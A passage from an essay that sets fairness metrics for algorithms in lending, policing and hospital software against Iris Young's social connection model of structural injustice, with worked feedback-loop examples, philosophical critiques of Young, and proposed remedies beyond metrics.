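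The test also misses the problem in the hospital study. In a society with equal access to care, spending would be a better guide to illness than it is now, so low spending passes the test as evidence of low need. The test detects evidence that is informative because of injustice, but not evidence that injustice has made less informative. To detect the latter, an auditor needs to compare the score with a better measure of health, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

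Passing the test also does not mean that the people affected have no complaint. The residents whom officers stop by mistake after a camera alert still live in a neighbourhood that segregation and neglect made dangerous. Loi and his co-authors accept this and claim only that the camera system is fairer in one respect.

### How much a better target changes

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that label biases are "fixable", and the manufacturer's 84% reduction supports that conclusion in this case. The correction could also provide Black patients with some of the care they had been missing, because they would get more places in a programme that offers nurses and appointments. Unlike Mandy's loan in Kasirzadeh's example, which did nothing about the housing shortage, this change to one algorithm would reduce a deprivation that Young counted as part of structural injustice.

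A new target would not remove the causes of that deprivation or give the programme more places. Patients who were not selected would still have the same trouble getting to a clinic, and doctors would still treat some of them differently. The $1,801 gap would shrink only to the extent that giving more of the places to Black patients raised spending on them.

A better prediction target also has to exist, and courts have no full record of offending to use instead of arrests. A mortgage lender, by contrast, may have a perfectly accurate record of defaults. Better data about defaults would not help the single mother in Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach's example, who needs childcare.

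Young would also have asked who chooses the target. A software company decided to use cost as a measure of need, and hospitals bought the product. The patients whose illnesses the product understated do not seem to have been consulted. If the company switched the target from cost to health, more of those patients would get a nurse, but they would have no more say in how the next score is designed.

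## Whether fair decisions reduce inequality over time

A health system that changed its target would also change its future data, because patients who get a nurse this year may be healthier next year. Fairness metrics compare groups on one set of decisions and do not track such changes, so a lender could pass the same audit every year while the gap between two groups kept growing. Young, by contrast, described a process in which the results of people's actions become the conditions under which they act next.

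### How one decision affects the next

Decisions change people's lives and also the data that later decisions rely on. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes five feedback loops according to what the decision changes. Lending offers an example of each:

- Sampling: people whom lenders keep rejecting may stop applying.
- Individual: a borrower who spends the loan on training may earn more and find the next loan easier to repay.
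- Feature: a default lowers the borrower's credit score.
- Outcome: a lender that expects a default may charge a high interest rate, which makes a default more likely.
- Model: the lender finds out only whether the people it accepted repaid, and it trains its next model on their records.

In the outcome loop, as in Young's example of the suburbs, acting on a belief helps make it true.

### Credit scores after a loan

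*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) presents the best-known model of such effects. It covers a single round of lending to two groups. Each applicant has a credit score, which indicates the chance of repayment. The bank sets a minimum score for each group and lends to everyone above it. Borrowers gain points if they repay and lose points if they default. On average, the scores of rejected applicants stay the same. Liu and colleagues call a rise in a group's average score "improvement", no change "stagnation" and a fall "decline".

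In their simulations, repayment adds 75 points and default subtracts 150. For a borrower whose chance of repaying is p, the expected change is:

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

The average change in a borrower's score is zero when p, the probability of repayment, is two thirds. A borrower with a 90% chance of repaying gains 52.5 points on average. One with a 60% chance loses 15, even though most such borrowers repay, because a default lowers the score by twice as many points as a repayment raises it.

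A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even on people with an 80% chance of repaying. If it seeks only profit, it lends only to people above that point. They can all expect their scores to rise, so the bank does not lower either group's average. But it turns away people with a 67% to 80% chance of repaying, who would also have gained on average. A fairness rule can help a disadvantaged group by getting loans to these people, but it can hurt the group if it also leads the bank to lend to people below 67%, whose scores would fall on average.

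### When equal lending rates help or hurt

Suppose group A has 100 members. Twenty have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 50% chance. On average, a loan raises the scores of the first subgroup by 52.5 points and the second by 7.5, but lowers those of the third by 37.5. The bank lends first to the applicants most likely to repay.

| Share of group A that gets a loan | Change in group A's average score | Result |
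|---|---|---|
| 20% (the bank's own choice) | +10.5 | Improvement |
| 40% | +12.0 | Improvement |
| 72% | 0 | Stagnation |
| 80% | −3.0 | Decline |

In group B, 80% of people have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 50% chance. Without any rule, the bank would lend to 80% of group B and 20% of group A. Statistical parity requires it to lend to the same share of each group, and it will choose the most profitable share.

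That rate depends on the relative sizes of the groups. If the bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, it expects to earn 0.5 on a borrower with a 90% chance of repaying and to lose 1.5 on one with a 50% chance. Raising the common rate from 40% to 80% adds borrowers with a 90% chance from group B and borrowers with a 50% chance from group A. This is profitable only if group B is more than three times as large as group A. So if group A makes up less than a quarter of the applicants, the bank lends to 80% of each group, and group A's average score falls. If group A makes up between a quarter and a half, the bank lends to 40% of each group, which is the best possible rate for group A. An auditor would find statistical parity in both cases.

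Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied their model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Equal lending rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers when the bank lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repayment, but not when it lost ten times as much. At the higher loss, the bank breaks even only at a 91% chance of repayment, so it lends to fewer white applicants, and the common lending rate stays low enough not to reduce Black borrowers' average score.

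They also tested equality of opportunity (equal approval rates among people who would repay), which caused no decline with either bank. But they proved that it can cause decline under other conditions, and that it can even make a bank lend less to a disadvantaged group than it would for profit alone.

The case for fairness rules is stronger if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's chances of repaying. Some people it gives a 60% chance may really have an 80% chance, and lending to them would raise their scores. Liu and colleagues also suggest a more direct approach: the bank could choose the loans that most raise the disadvantaged group's average score, within a limit on lost profit. In the example, it would lend to 40% of group A whatever the group's size. But the bank would need a reliable forecast of how loans affect borrowers, which is harder to make than a forecast of repayment.

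### Runaway feedback in policing

Lending changes borrowers, but a decision can also distort the next one by changing only the data. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows this with an urn of coloured balls that stand for crime records, with one colour for each of a city's two neighbourhoods. The police draw a ball at random, put it back and patrol the neighbourhood of that colour. If they discover a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour, which makes them more likely to patrol that neighbourhood again.

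Suppose a patrol has an 11% chance of discovering a crime in the north of the city and a 10% chance in the south. If the police divided their patrols in proportion to these rates, about 52% would go north. In the urn model, the share going north instead approaches 100%.

In a simpler version, a city splits its 1,000 monthly patrols equally across areas at first, then divides them each month according to where police discovered crimes the month before.

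| Month | Patrols in the north | Patrols in the south | Crimes found in the north | Crimes found in the south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 55 | 50 |
| 2 | 524 | 476 | 58 | 48 |
| 11 | 722 | 278 | 79 | 28 |
| 26 | 916 | 84 | 101 | 8 |
| 51 | 992 | 8 | 109 | 1 |

The ratio of northern to southern patrols grows by a tenth every month. The north has slightly more crime per patrol, and the city counts that difference again each month, on top of the extra patrols it has already sent. In the urn model, patrols also end up concentrated in the north, but much more slowly, because old records keep their weight.

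An auditor who compared the forecasts with the records would see nothing wrong. In month 11 the city expects 72% of discoveries to be in the north, and the police make 74% of them there. By month 51 both figures are 99%. The forecasts fit the records more closely over time, while the patrols move further from the actual pattern of crime. The problem of a flawed target variable therefore gets worse as the system is used.

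Ensign and colleagues also found a remedy: discarding a larger share of the records from the more heavily patrolled area. In month 11, the city could keep each northern record with a probability of 28% and each southern one with a probability of 72%, so that each probability equals the other area's share of patrols. It would keep about 22 northern records and 20 southern ones, and the north's share of the next month's patrols would return to 52%. Including crimes that residents report weakens the feedback but does not remove it. Discarding records does not change the reasons why one area has more crime than the other.

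### Lending simulations since 2025

Newer work extends these models to more rounds and more kinds of feedback, and sometimes reverses their conclusions. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses the same credit data, with the same 75-point gain for repaying and 150-point loss for defaulting, but in its main simulation a rejected applicant loses 50 points. An applicant with a 60% chance of repaying still loses 15 points on average with a loan, but would lose 50 without one. A loan is therefore better for the applicant than refusal whenever the chance of repayment exceeds 44%. In the earlier example, group A's average would now fall by 13 points if 80% of its members got loans and by 29.5 if only 20% did, so the equal-rates rule that seemed harmful would reduce the group's loss.

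Valdrighi and colleagues tested whether fairer lending can also benefit the lender. They simulated 500,000 applicants and a lender that loses five times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. In one version, the lender gives some weight to reducing the rejection rate of the worse-off group. It then accepts Black applicants with somewhat lower scores, which costs it little at first, and those who repay return as better customers. After one round, the lender loses less than if it had ignored fairness, and it rejects fewer Black applicants.

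In another version, the lender tries to equalise the two groups' rejection rates, partly by raising the minimum score for white applicants (from about 600 to 700 at some settings). White applicants make up 88% of the data, so the lender loses more business from them than it gains from Black applicants. A regulator who looked only at the gap in rejection rates could not tell whether a lender had closed it by accepting more people or by rejecting more.

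The same work warns that error rates can improve as applicants become worse off. In an extreme case where scores can fall after a default but never rise, the lender becomes more accurate as Black applicants become less likely to repay. Its own loans have damaged their credit, so rejecting them is now the correct decision. Metrics that count wrongful rejections can improve in a similar way. Suppose a lender rejects 40 people who would have repaid, and the lack of credit leaves 30 of them unable to repay a later loan. If the lender rejects all 40 again, only ten of those rejections count as mistakes.

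*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses census data to model 12,000 men and 12,000 women over thousands of rounds. They apply for loans, gain wealth when they repay, and apply more often if their group is richer or has had more approvals. A simulated lender learns by trial and error to pursue the aim the researchers set. The table shows the results, averaged over ten runs, for a lender that accounts for how its decisions affect later applications.

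| The lender's aim | Final gap in average wealth between men and women | Lender's total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 1,181 | 7.5 million |
| Profit and equality of opportunity | 1,087 | 7.4 million |
| Profit and a small wealth gap | 46.5 | 4.9 million |

Equality of opportunity made almost no difference, and the results varied more between runs than between the first two aims. The lender soon approved men and women at nearly the same rate and then went back to maximising profit. But men started out richer and applied more, while women gradually stopped applying, and in the end men filed four times as many applications as women. The metric covers only people who apply. If a lender approves half of 400 applications from men and half of 100 from women, it treats applicants equally and still makes 200 loans to men and 50 to women.

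Palit and colleagues conclude that lenders should aim at equal outcomes, but their own results suggest that the choice of outcome matters just as much. When the lender instead tried to raise the average wealth of the poorer group, the final gap was 3,082, far larger than with no fairness aim. A simpler learning method that pursued a small wealth gap left a gap of 745, with women's wealth growing about five times as fast as men's. The simulation also favours generous lending, because a default costs the borrower nothing and so the decline that Liu and colleagues warned about cannot occur.

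*Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025), another simulation using synthetic data, finds that a one-time correction may not be enough to address long-standing gaps, and that education and employment policies may also be necessary.

*Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) comes closest to Young's idea that injustice can arise without wrongdoing. It argues that chance and network effects can create long-term unfairness even when every decision is fair, efficient and based on merit. For example, if one of two equally able groups happens to get more jobs one year, its members may hear about more openings from friends the next. An auditor who examined each hiring decision separately would find no unfairness.

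### Policing in Baltimore and Los Angeles

Simulations with real crime records have confirmed the feedback in policing, but not always in the direction critics expected. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore, starting in January 2019. It compared a model based on the commercial system PredPol with two versions of hot-spot policing, an older method that sends officers to places where crimes cluster. One version used the past month's records and the other a longer history. The study ran each of eight settings 20 times, varying the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents reported crimes.

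Patrols guided by PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. In six, they also had the smallest difference between Black and white neighbourhoods in the number of police relative to crime. But they became more unevenly spread across neighbourhoods over time in all eight settings. The same happened in six settings under hot-spot policing with recent records, and in three under the version with a longer history. A city that compared the systems for a few months might therefore choose the one that would concentrate patrols the most over several years.

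Patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when PredPol used only records of aggravated assault, but towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when it used all crimes. In an earlier simulation of drug policing in Oakland, by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, patrols concentrated in poor and minority areas. Feedback can magnify differences in the records whichever group they disadvantage, so a feedback loop alone does not show structural injustice in Young's sense. The effect of patrols on residents also matters. Semsar and colleagues cite the legal scholar Michelle Alexander, who argues that police often bring a sense of safety to white neighbourhoods but fear and instability to Black ones.

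Their simulation treats the city's incomplete database as a full list of crimes and assumes that patrols do not prevent any. *FairSense* (2025) gives a more general method for analysing the long-term fairness of such systems, and includes a policing example in which officers go to the 50 places with the highest predicted crime. Its results also depend on what the analyst assumes about crime and detection.

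Evidence from actual patrols is much scarcer. Semsar and colleagues describe a randomised trial in Los Angeles, published in 2018, in which human analysts chose 20 hot spots on some days and an algorithm chose them on others. The trial found no significant racial difference in arrests between the two kinds of day, which is some evidence against an immediate racial effect of switching to the algorithm. But the trial did not examine how patrols become concentrated after long use, so it does not test the runaway effect.

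Long-term experiments in lending are hard to justify. Palit and colleagues point out that researchers would have to subject real people to rules they expect to harm some of them. Existing credit data cannot replace such experiments, because the data usually record what happened under a single lending rule.

### What the models hold fixed

This research supports Kasirzadeh's argument better than a fictional loan can, because it identifies conditions under which a lender can satisfy a metric while the group the metric is meant to help falls further behind. It also counts against the view that structural processes cannot be calculated, since Palit and colleagues model a simple process of the kind Young described. But as with the admissions theorem, each model's results hold only for the rules written into that model.

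Some of these rules are simplifications that researchers can remove. Liu and colleagues assume fixed gains and losses on each loan, so the bank cannot charge riskier borrowers more. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) describes economic models in which interest rates respond to fairness requirements and the pool of applicants changes with lending policy.

The missing housing market is a bigger problem for cases like Sandy's. The credit-score models update each borrower separately, so one person's loan does not affect anyone else's prospects. Suppose 50 families want to buy homes in a town with 30 for sale. A bank approves loans for all of them, and the 30 who buy repay on time and gain 75 points each. This would be an improvement in the model, but 20 families still have no home, and the buyers probably paid more because everyone could bid higher, as in Mandy's city. An economist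 could add a housing market to the model, but only after noticing that it was missing.

Rules also determine how many points borrowers gain or lose. A loan raises a borrower's score on average only if the chance of repayment exceeds the default penalty divided by the sum of the penalty and the repayment reward. Valdrighi and colleagues also try rewards of 37.5 and 150 points, which change the two-thirds threshold to 80% and 50%, respectively. A borrower with a 60% chance of repaying, who loses 15 points on average under the original numbers, would gain 30 if repayment earned 150 points. Whether a loan to that person counts as reckless therefore depends partly on how someone decided to score repayments and defaults. Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that credit scores may reflect structural inequality, but their analysis takes the scores as given.

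Young thought structural injustice lay partly in the threat of deprivation, and a model can estimate how that threat grows or shrinks under different rules. Such estimates could help her project by showing which rules keep a gap in place. But she thought the injustice also lay in domination, which concerns who makes the rules. Borrowers cannot change the reward, though a researcher can raise it from 75 points to 150 in the model. The bank also chooses the lending policy on group A's behalf, even when it chooses the one that raises the group's average score the most.

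## Who must act, and what they can do besides adjusting a metric

A fairness metric does not identify who would have to give borrowers a say in a bank's lending rules. A single developer can use a metric to find a gap, adjust the model or the threshold, test again, and stop when the figures match. Young gave many people a task that none of them can complete alone, and she left them to work out much of what it involves.

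### Two models of responsibility

Young called the usual way of assigning responsibility the liability model. Someone traces a harm to a particular person or organisation, checks that this agent acted voluntarily and knew enough about the situation, and then demands punishment or compensation. Young also included strict liability, under which people must pay for some harms they neither intended nor could control. She thought both law and morality need this model. A bank that redlines a district deserves blame and punishment, and so does a landlord who lets a building decay. But under the liability model nobody is responsible for Sandy's trouble, so people tend to conclude that it is a misfortune.

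For such cases Young proposed the social connection model, under which everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a responsibility to help change it. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) describes five features that separate the two models.

| | Liability model | Social connection model |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Particular agents, and finding them usually clears everyone else | All who contribute to the process, even if some of them have also committed crimes |
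| What people judge | A departure from a normal situation that they assume to be acceptable | The normal situation itself |
| Direction in time | Mainly backward, to an event that is over | Mainly forward, to a process that is still going on |
| How people hold the responsibility | Separately | Together, because nobody can isolate one person's part in the result |
| How they discharge it | By accepting punishment or paying compensation | Only by joining others in collective action |

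Young's main example in that essay is the clothing industry. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes from an importer, which passed its specifications to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, who divided the work among small factories and people sewing at home. A factory manager who hires thugs to beat workers commits a crime, but one who pays very low wages can often say, with some truth, that the firms higher up the chain make it impossible to pay more. If campaigners got one such factory closed, two more would probably open somewhere else.

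Medical software reaches patients through a similar chain. The software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted spending, and so did competing products, so a hospital that cancelled its contract might well have bought another tool with the same fault.

Young's 2003 lecture said that people have considerable discretion over how they take up their responsibility, a feature that does not appear separately in the later list. She relied on the philosopher Robert Goodin's distinction between duty and responsibility. A person fulfils a duty by doing what a rule requires. A responsibility is for bringing about a result, so a person can follow every rule and still fail to discharge it. By this distinction, a requirement to equalise approval rates is a duty, which a developer can fulfil completely while the applicants go on losing their homes.

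History also matters in Young's model, because people often have to look far into the past to understand how a process works. She wanted them to use that understanding to change the process, not to find someone to punish.

### What each person should do

Nearly everyone takes part in many unjust processes, so under the social connection model everyone could end up responsible for everything. In her lecture, Young suggested that people give more weight to severe injustices, such as widespread and lasting violations of basic rights. She also offered four guides for deciding what to do: connection, power, privilege and interest. In her last book, she replaced connection with "collective ability", which fits the model better because connection is already what makes people responsible.

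Power is a person's influence over the process. A zoning official can do more about rents than a tenant can, and organisations without the resources to fight every injustice should concentrate on those they can influence most. People with privilege benefit from the process, but they may not control it. A well-paid buyer of a renovated flat has little power over the housing market but can adapt to new rules without serious hardship. Young thought such people had a special responsibility to support reform.

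The people who are worst off have the strongest interest in change, because they have the most to gain from it, and they often know best how a proposed reform would work in practice. Young cites research showing that employer-sponsored factory inspections often achieved nothing, or even harmed workers, when they did not involve workers in a meaningful way. Collective ability is the ability of groups such as unions, churches, student associations and shareholders to coordinate their existing members.

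Kasirzadeh uses these guides to develop what she calls "responsible algorithmic fairness". In her story of Mandy, who gets a fair loan in an unfair housing market, she assigns responsibility to the algorithm's owners and designers, the technology company and its employees. The few people with the power to choose a metric should also assess whether their choice contributes to structural injustice. Privileged people in the industry should devote some of their resources to working against it. A computer scientist is also a citizen, though specialisation can make her forget this, and as a citizen she should work against structural injustice as far as she can.

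The bank that bought the algorithm also belongs on this list, because it can write conditions into its contract with the developer and it earns interest on Mandy's debt.

Kasirzadeh also wants researchers to weigh a change to an algorithm against other ways of dealing with the same problem. In Mandy's city, that might mean comparing fairer loans with new housing. Kasirzadeh leaves the method for making such comparisons to future work across disciplines.

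Interest is the hardest of the guides to apply to a company. Kasirzadeh addresses powerful organisations to the extent that they have a stake in ending injustice, but Young observed that those with the most power often gain the most from keeping things as they are. She therefore expected weaker groups to put pressure on stronger ones. A review of *Responsibility for Justice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes the means she recommended: "vocal criticism, organized contestation, a measure of indignation, and concerted public pressure".

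### Whether taking part makes people responsible

In *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, the philosopher Gunnemyr reads Young as saying that people are responsible for changing an unjust process if and only if they take part in it. He disagrees, because in his view taking part is neither necessary nor sufficient for that responsibility.

Some people seem responsible for addressing a problem even though they take no part in it. Activists who campaign against the trade in rhino horn don't buy or sell it, yet they think they ought to oppose the trade, and few would say they are wrong. The researchers who exposed the racial gap in the hospital software also hadn't designed or sold the software. If they had noticed the gap and kept quiet, many people would have thought less of them, simply because they had been in a position to help.

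McKeown has suggested a broader reading, on which everyone in the global economy is connected to every injustice within it. Gunnemyr replies that this makes the connection much less persuasive, because it is hard to believe that buying bread at a local supermarket gives someone a responsibility for forced prostitution in Thailand. He also imagines scientists who live entirely outside the global economy and invent a cheap way to improve conditions in clothing factories. They would surely have some responsibility to share it. Young's own guides make people's ability to help central to what they should do, so it would be odd if that ability had no bearing on whether they were responsible at all.

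Other people take part in structural injustice without seeming responsible. A garment worker may lose her job if she complains, and some girls in debt bondage in Thai brothels cannot leave the building. Young could reply that people have discretion over when to act, but some never get a chance to. She could also say that her model does not blame anyone, but she held that people who fail to act deserve criticism. Gunnemyr points out that criticising a captive for failing to organise is hardly better than blaming her.

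He proposes that people who take part have an obligation that other obligations can outweigh, and that those with no reasonable opportunity to act are excused. Taking part is usually a sign of a deeper reason for responsibility. Participants may have helped cause the injustice, benefited from it or acted wrongly, or they may be able to reduce it or belong to the same community as its victims.

This version is more useful than Young's for software because it distinguishes between people whom "participation" groups together. The manufacturer of the hospital tool helped cause the harm and made money from it. An outside researcher may have only the ability to help. A patient whose insurance claims went into the training data also participated, in a sense, but probably never heard of the product. Most of Young's guides still apply, since power is a form of ability and privilege a form of benefit.

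### Responsibility without blame

Young avoided assigning blame partly for practical reasons. People who feel accused tend to make excuses or accuse someone else, which makes cooperation harder. If campaigners tell shoe buyers they are to blame for conditions in a distant factory, the buyers may dismiss the whole movement as absurd.

Barry and Ferracioli (2013), in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, doubt that blame has this effect. The anti-sweatshop campaign succeeded partly because it blamed large companies such as Nike, and ordinary shoppers easily understood the accusation.

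They also deny that finding one agent liable clears the others. Suppose Alice and Helen each light a fire big enough to burn down Tony's house, and the fires join. Neither fire makes a difference to the outcome, because the other would have burned down the house anyway, but courts would hold both women liable. Young thought the liability model could not apply to ordinary consumers because no single purchase makes a difference to the outcome. The two fires show that a liability model doesn't have to require that each person's act make a difference.

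Their most serious objection concerns people who fail to act. If responsibility looks only forward, a company that ignores an injustice for twenty years has no more responsibility at the end than it had at the beginning, so it has little incentive to act now. This can also be unfair to others. A government that has wasted its money on weapons could say that it can't afford to improve working conditions, and leave more careful governments to pay. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum made a similar argument in her foreword to Young's last book, that someone who puts off a responsibility for too long can deserve blame.

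Young could accept this without giving up her main idea. Gunnemyr compares the case to that of a new chief executive at a company in financial trouble. The executive did not cause the trouble, but has a responsibility to deal with it and would deserve blame for doing nothing. Kasirzadeh already holds that we sometimes rightly blame people who fail to take such responsibilities seriously. Blame then does not explain why people are responsible, but they can be blamed if they do nothing.

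### Injustice that someone could prevent

In Browne and McKeown's volume, McKeown argues that Young paid too little attention to power, and divides structural injustice into three types:

- Pure: nobody intended or could foresee the injustice, and no existing agent has the capacity to remedy it.
- Avoidable: the injustice is foreseeable, and powerful agents could remedy it but fail to do so.
- Deliberate: powerful agents could remedy the injustice but keep it going because they benefit from it.

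Pure structural injustice may be rare. McKeown's best candidate is climate change, and even there she thinks companies and states could do much more than they do. She classes sweatshops as deliberate because clothing companies lobby to keep labour cheap. She holds the powerful agents morally responsible in both avoidable and deliberate cases, which is a departure from Young's model.

On this account, Sandy's situation is avoidable. McKeown cites the sociologist Matthew Desmond, who found that about 90% of landlords in American housing courts have lawyers, compared with about 10% of tenants. A programme in the South Bronx gave families legal aid between 2005 and 2008 and prevented eviction in 86% of cases. Some of those families might have kept their homes anyway, so the figure probably overstates the programme's effect. Still, it suggests that a city can reduce evictions without waiting for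 every landlord, lender and home buyer to change.

McKeown also thinks landlords could charge less and evict fewer people. This claim is less convincing for small landlords with mortgages, who may lose their buildings if they charge much less than their competitors. Governments can change the rules for all landlords at once, so the case for calling the injustice avoidable rests mainly on what governments can do.

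McKeown explains such power using the work of the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg. A teacher's grades give the teacher power over students only because parents, universities and employers act on them. Similarly, a risk score cannot keep anyone in jail unless a judge relies on it. The people who buy and use algorithms therefore give developers much of their power, and they can withdraw it. People with little power can press buyers and users to withdraw it. They can also organise a group to oppose the powerful, such as a union, or find another source of what they need, as a tenant could if the city offered social housing.

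Mantouvalou places more of the responsibility on the state. In *State-Mediated Structural Injustice*, on the Blog of the APA, she describes Toni, a care worker who gets her jobs through an employment agency. Toni's hours are irregular, nobody pays her for travelling between clients, and in some months she struggles to pay the rent. She wants steadier work and hopes to go to university. But to receive benefits while she looks for a job, she has to apply for a certain number of vacancies each month, including agency work. If she refuses, she loses the benefits, so she ends up back in agency work.

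No employer or official breaks the law in Toni's story, but particular laws help keep her in her position. One set of rules gives agency workers fewer rights, and another pushes her into agency work. Mantouvalou suspects that a closer look at eviction and welfare laws would reveal something similar in Sandy's case. Barry and Ferracioli similarly blame politicians who decided not to invest in social housing.

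A fairness metric would not detect the problem with Toni's benefits. Suppose the benefits office used software to predict which claimants would fail to apply for enough jobs, and the software's error rates were the same for every group. Even if it classified Toni correctly, the rule would still force her to choose between agency work and destitution.

Toni's case may still fit Browne's account, despite its emphasis on untraceability, because Browne is interested in how cases move between untraceable harm and harm that someone can trace to a fault, which belongs under the liability model. The hospital software can illustrate such a move. The manufacturer was following normal industry practice when it first chose to predict cost. Once it had confirmed the racial gap and knew how to remove most of it, any decision to go on selling the old version would have been a traceable fault. An audit can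 therefore help turn a problem that is nobody's fault into one that a particular company has to answer for. Browne's book *Political Responsibility and Tech Governance* examines who has political responsibility for the structural effects of AI and of reproductive and genetic technologies.

### AI benchmarks as an avoidable injustice

In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) apply McKeown's categories to benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI models. A benchmark combines a set of questions, the answers its makers treat as correct, and a metric that turns a model's answers into a score. Public rankings of these scores bring the winners publicity, users and trust. Nobody planned the resulting competition, and Branford and Kraft assume that most researchers in it want to build good tests.

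They argue that the race nevertheless harms people in ways that match four of Young's five forms of oppression. Researchers everywhere work to raise the scores, but rich companies are best placed to profit from the improvements (exploitation). Small laboratories cannot afford the computing power to compete, and work on less widely used languages gets little attention (marginalisation). Skilled researchers have to chase targets they did not set (powerlessness). The tests use one culture's knowledge as the standard for everyone (cultural imperialism). An earlier study by Kraft and two co-authors examined 20 sets of test questions and found that several had too many questions about men and Western places. A developer who wants a high score on such a test has little reason to pay for data about the rest of the world.

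One of their examples is about who decides what a metric measures. Many researchers have used a tool called Perspective API to score how toxic a model's language is, and it became an accepted standard despite its known biases. An auditor could use it to show that a model is equally "toxic" towards two groups, even though neither group had any say in what counts as toxic.

Branford and Kraft call these injustices avoidable because critics have documented them for years and well-funded laboratories, which increasingly create the most popular benchmarks, could change them. They also describe how influence over a benchmark can create a conflict of interest. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and agreed with its maker, Epoch AI, to keep the partnership secret until OpenAI announced a model that did well on the benchmark.

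The argument is stronger for users than for researchers. Young's definition requires that large groups be under threat of domination or deprivation, and a scientist whose work gets few citations may face neither. Speakers of languages that developers rarely test face a more serious threat if schools or public offices come to rely on models that serve them badly. It is also unclear how much one laboratory could do alone, since its rivals would get the publicity if it stopped reporting the popular scores. Branford and Kraft accept that change will take collective action, but they assign more of the responsibility for it to the powerful laboratories.

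### Remedies beyond the metric

Even if everyone agreed on who was responsible, they would still have to choose a remedy. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes this point about Young's defence of the welfare state. People can accept that poverty has structural causes and still not know which programmes reduce it. That is mostly an empirical question, and the same question arises for proposals to replace or supplement fairness metrics.

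Laurens Naudts, who applies Young's forms of oppression to data-driven systems, favours inclusive decision-making, in which the people a system affects help to govern it. Patients might help to choose the hospital software's target variable, and they could object to predicting cost before anyone trained a model. Inclusive decision-making is the most direct answer to domination in Young's sense, and the factory inspections that failed without workers' involvement are some indirect evidence for it.

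Participation can also be superficial. Branford and Kraft discuss Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Critics say companies market such schemes as democratic while using the votes as free labour to improve their products. Voters cannot question what the models are for, and patients who could only rate the hospital software's scores would be in the same position.

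Ben Green proposes substantive algorithmic fairness, which would change both the decision and the social conditions around it. When two metrics conflict because groups have different base rates, Green wants reformers to ask what produced the difference and why the decision has such serious consequences. Legislators and courts would then have more to do than developers. They could use social determinants, such as school funding, to choose where to intervene.

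Lowering the stakes of a risk score could reduce racial differences in time served without changing the false positive rates. Using the COMPAS figures, if a high-risk score added one month to a sentence instead of ten, the average racial difference in time served by people who would not have reoffended would shrink from about two months to about a week. This is a calculation, not evidence from a real reform. A court that shortened sentences would also have to consider crimes people might commit after an earlier release.

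Davis and Williams want algorithms to help repair past injustice, an approach they call algorithmic reparation. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) describes an earlier version of the proposal, by Davis and other co-authors, as putting redress ahead of idealism. A lender that took this approach might offer formerly redlined districts better terms than other districts because earlier lenders had shut them out. Someone would have to decide who qualifies and how much they should receive, and calculating error rates cannot settle either question.

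Reparation fits awkwardly with Young's model. She saw little point in demanding compensation from everyone who had contributed to a structural injustice, because nobody could work out each person's share and the process producing the injustice would continue anyway. But reparations can also be forward-looking. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* describes them as a commitment to acknowledge past injustice and renew relationships of trust. It examines whether the organisation Tattle achieves something like this by building datasets in response to harm and neglect.

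*What Comes After Harm?* (2025) classifies how companies and others have responded to a large number of AI incidents, and finds that efforts at repair are uneven and provide little meaningful redress. Reparation might still work if someone seriously attempted it. But most documented incidents involve an identifiable system that went wrong, which should make redress easier than in a case like Sandy's.

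The simplest remedy is to refuse to use an algorithm. A hospital, court or city council can do this without the developer's consent, and engineers can decline to build the product. In 2020, Santa Cruz in California became the first American city to ban predictive policing. Refusing a system prevents the harm it would do, but the overall effect depends on what replaces it. In the Baltimore simulations, older hot-spot methods often concentrated patrols over time too. In the hospital study, doctors who could overrule the software corrected only a small part of its racial gap, so it is far from certain that they would have chosen fairly without it. A more promising alternative is to fund struggling schools directly, as Wisconsin could do instead of scoring its students.

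### What the law can enforce

Defenders of metrics can reply that a metric is enforceable now, while most of these remedies are not. An official in New York can ask an employer for the impact ratios that the city's hiring law requires, but could not check whether the employer's engineers had done enough to oppose structural injustice. Because Young emphasizes discretion, no rule could define exactly what counts as enough. Someone applying for jobs this year may benefit more from a modest test with legal force than from a more ambitious responsibility that others can ignore.

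The reply is strong, but it exaggerates how much the law enforces. New York's rule requires employers to obtain and publish the ratios but sets no minimum for them. The state comptroller also found that the city was enforcing the rule badly. Complaints, press reports and political pressure make officials take such a law more seriously, and these are forms of the collective action Young recommended.

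Remedies other than metrics can also become enforceable. Mantouvalou points out that campaigners, unions and voters can change the laws that trap people like Toni, and that lawyers can sometimes challenge those laws in court. She doesn't expect these efforts to end every structural injustice, but they can remove some of the barriers.

Purchasing rules can also turn a shared responsibility into a definite duty. In April 2003, while activists were pressing city governments over sweatshops, Milwaukee's council voted unanimously to buy clothing for city staff only from manufacturers that met certain labour standards. A public hospital could similarly refuse to buy any software that uses spending as a measure of need, and require that patients' representatives help choose the target variable. An inspector could check both conditions by reading the product's documentation and meeting minutes, which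 would be no harder than calculating an impact ratio.
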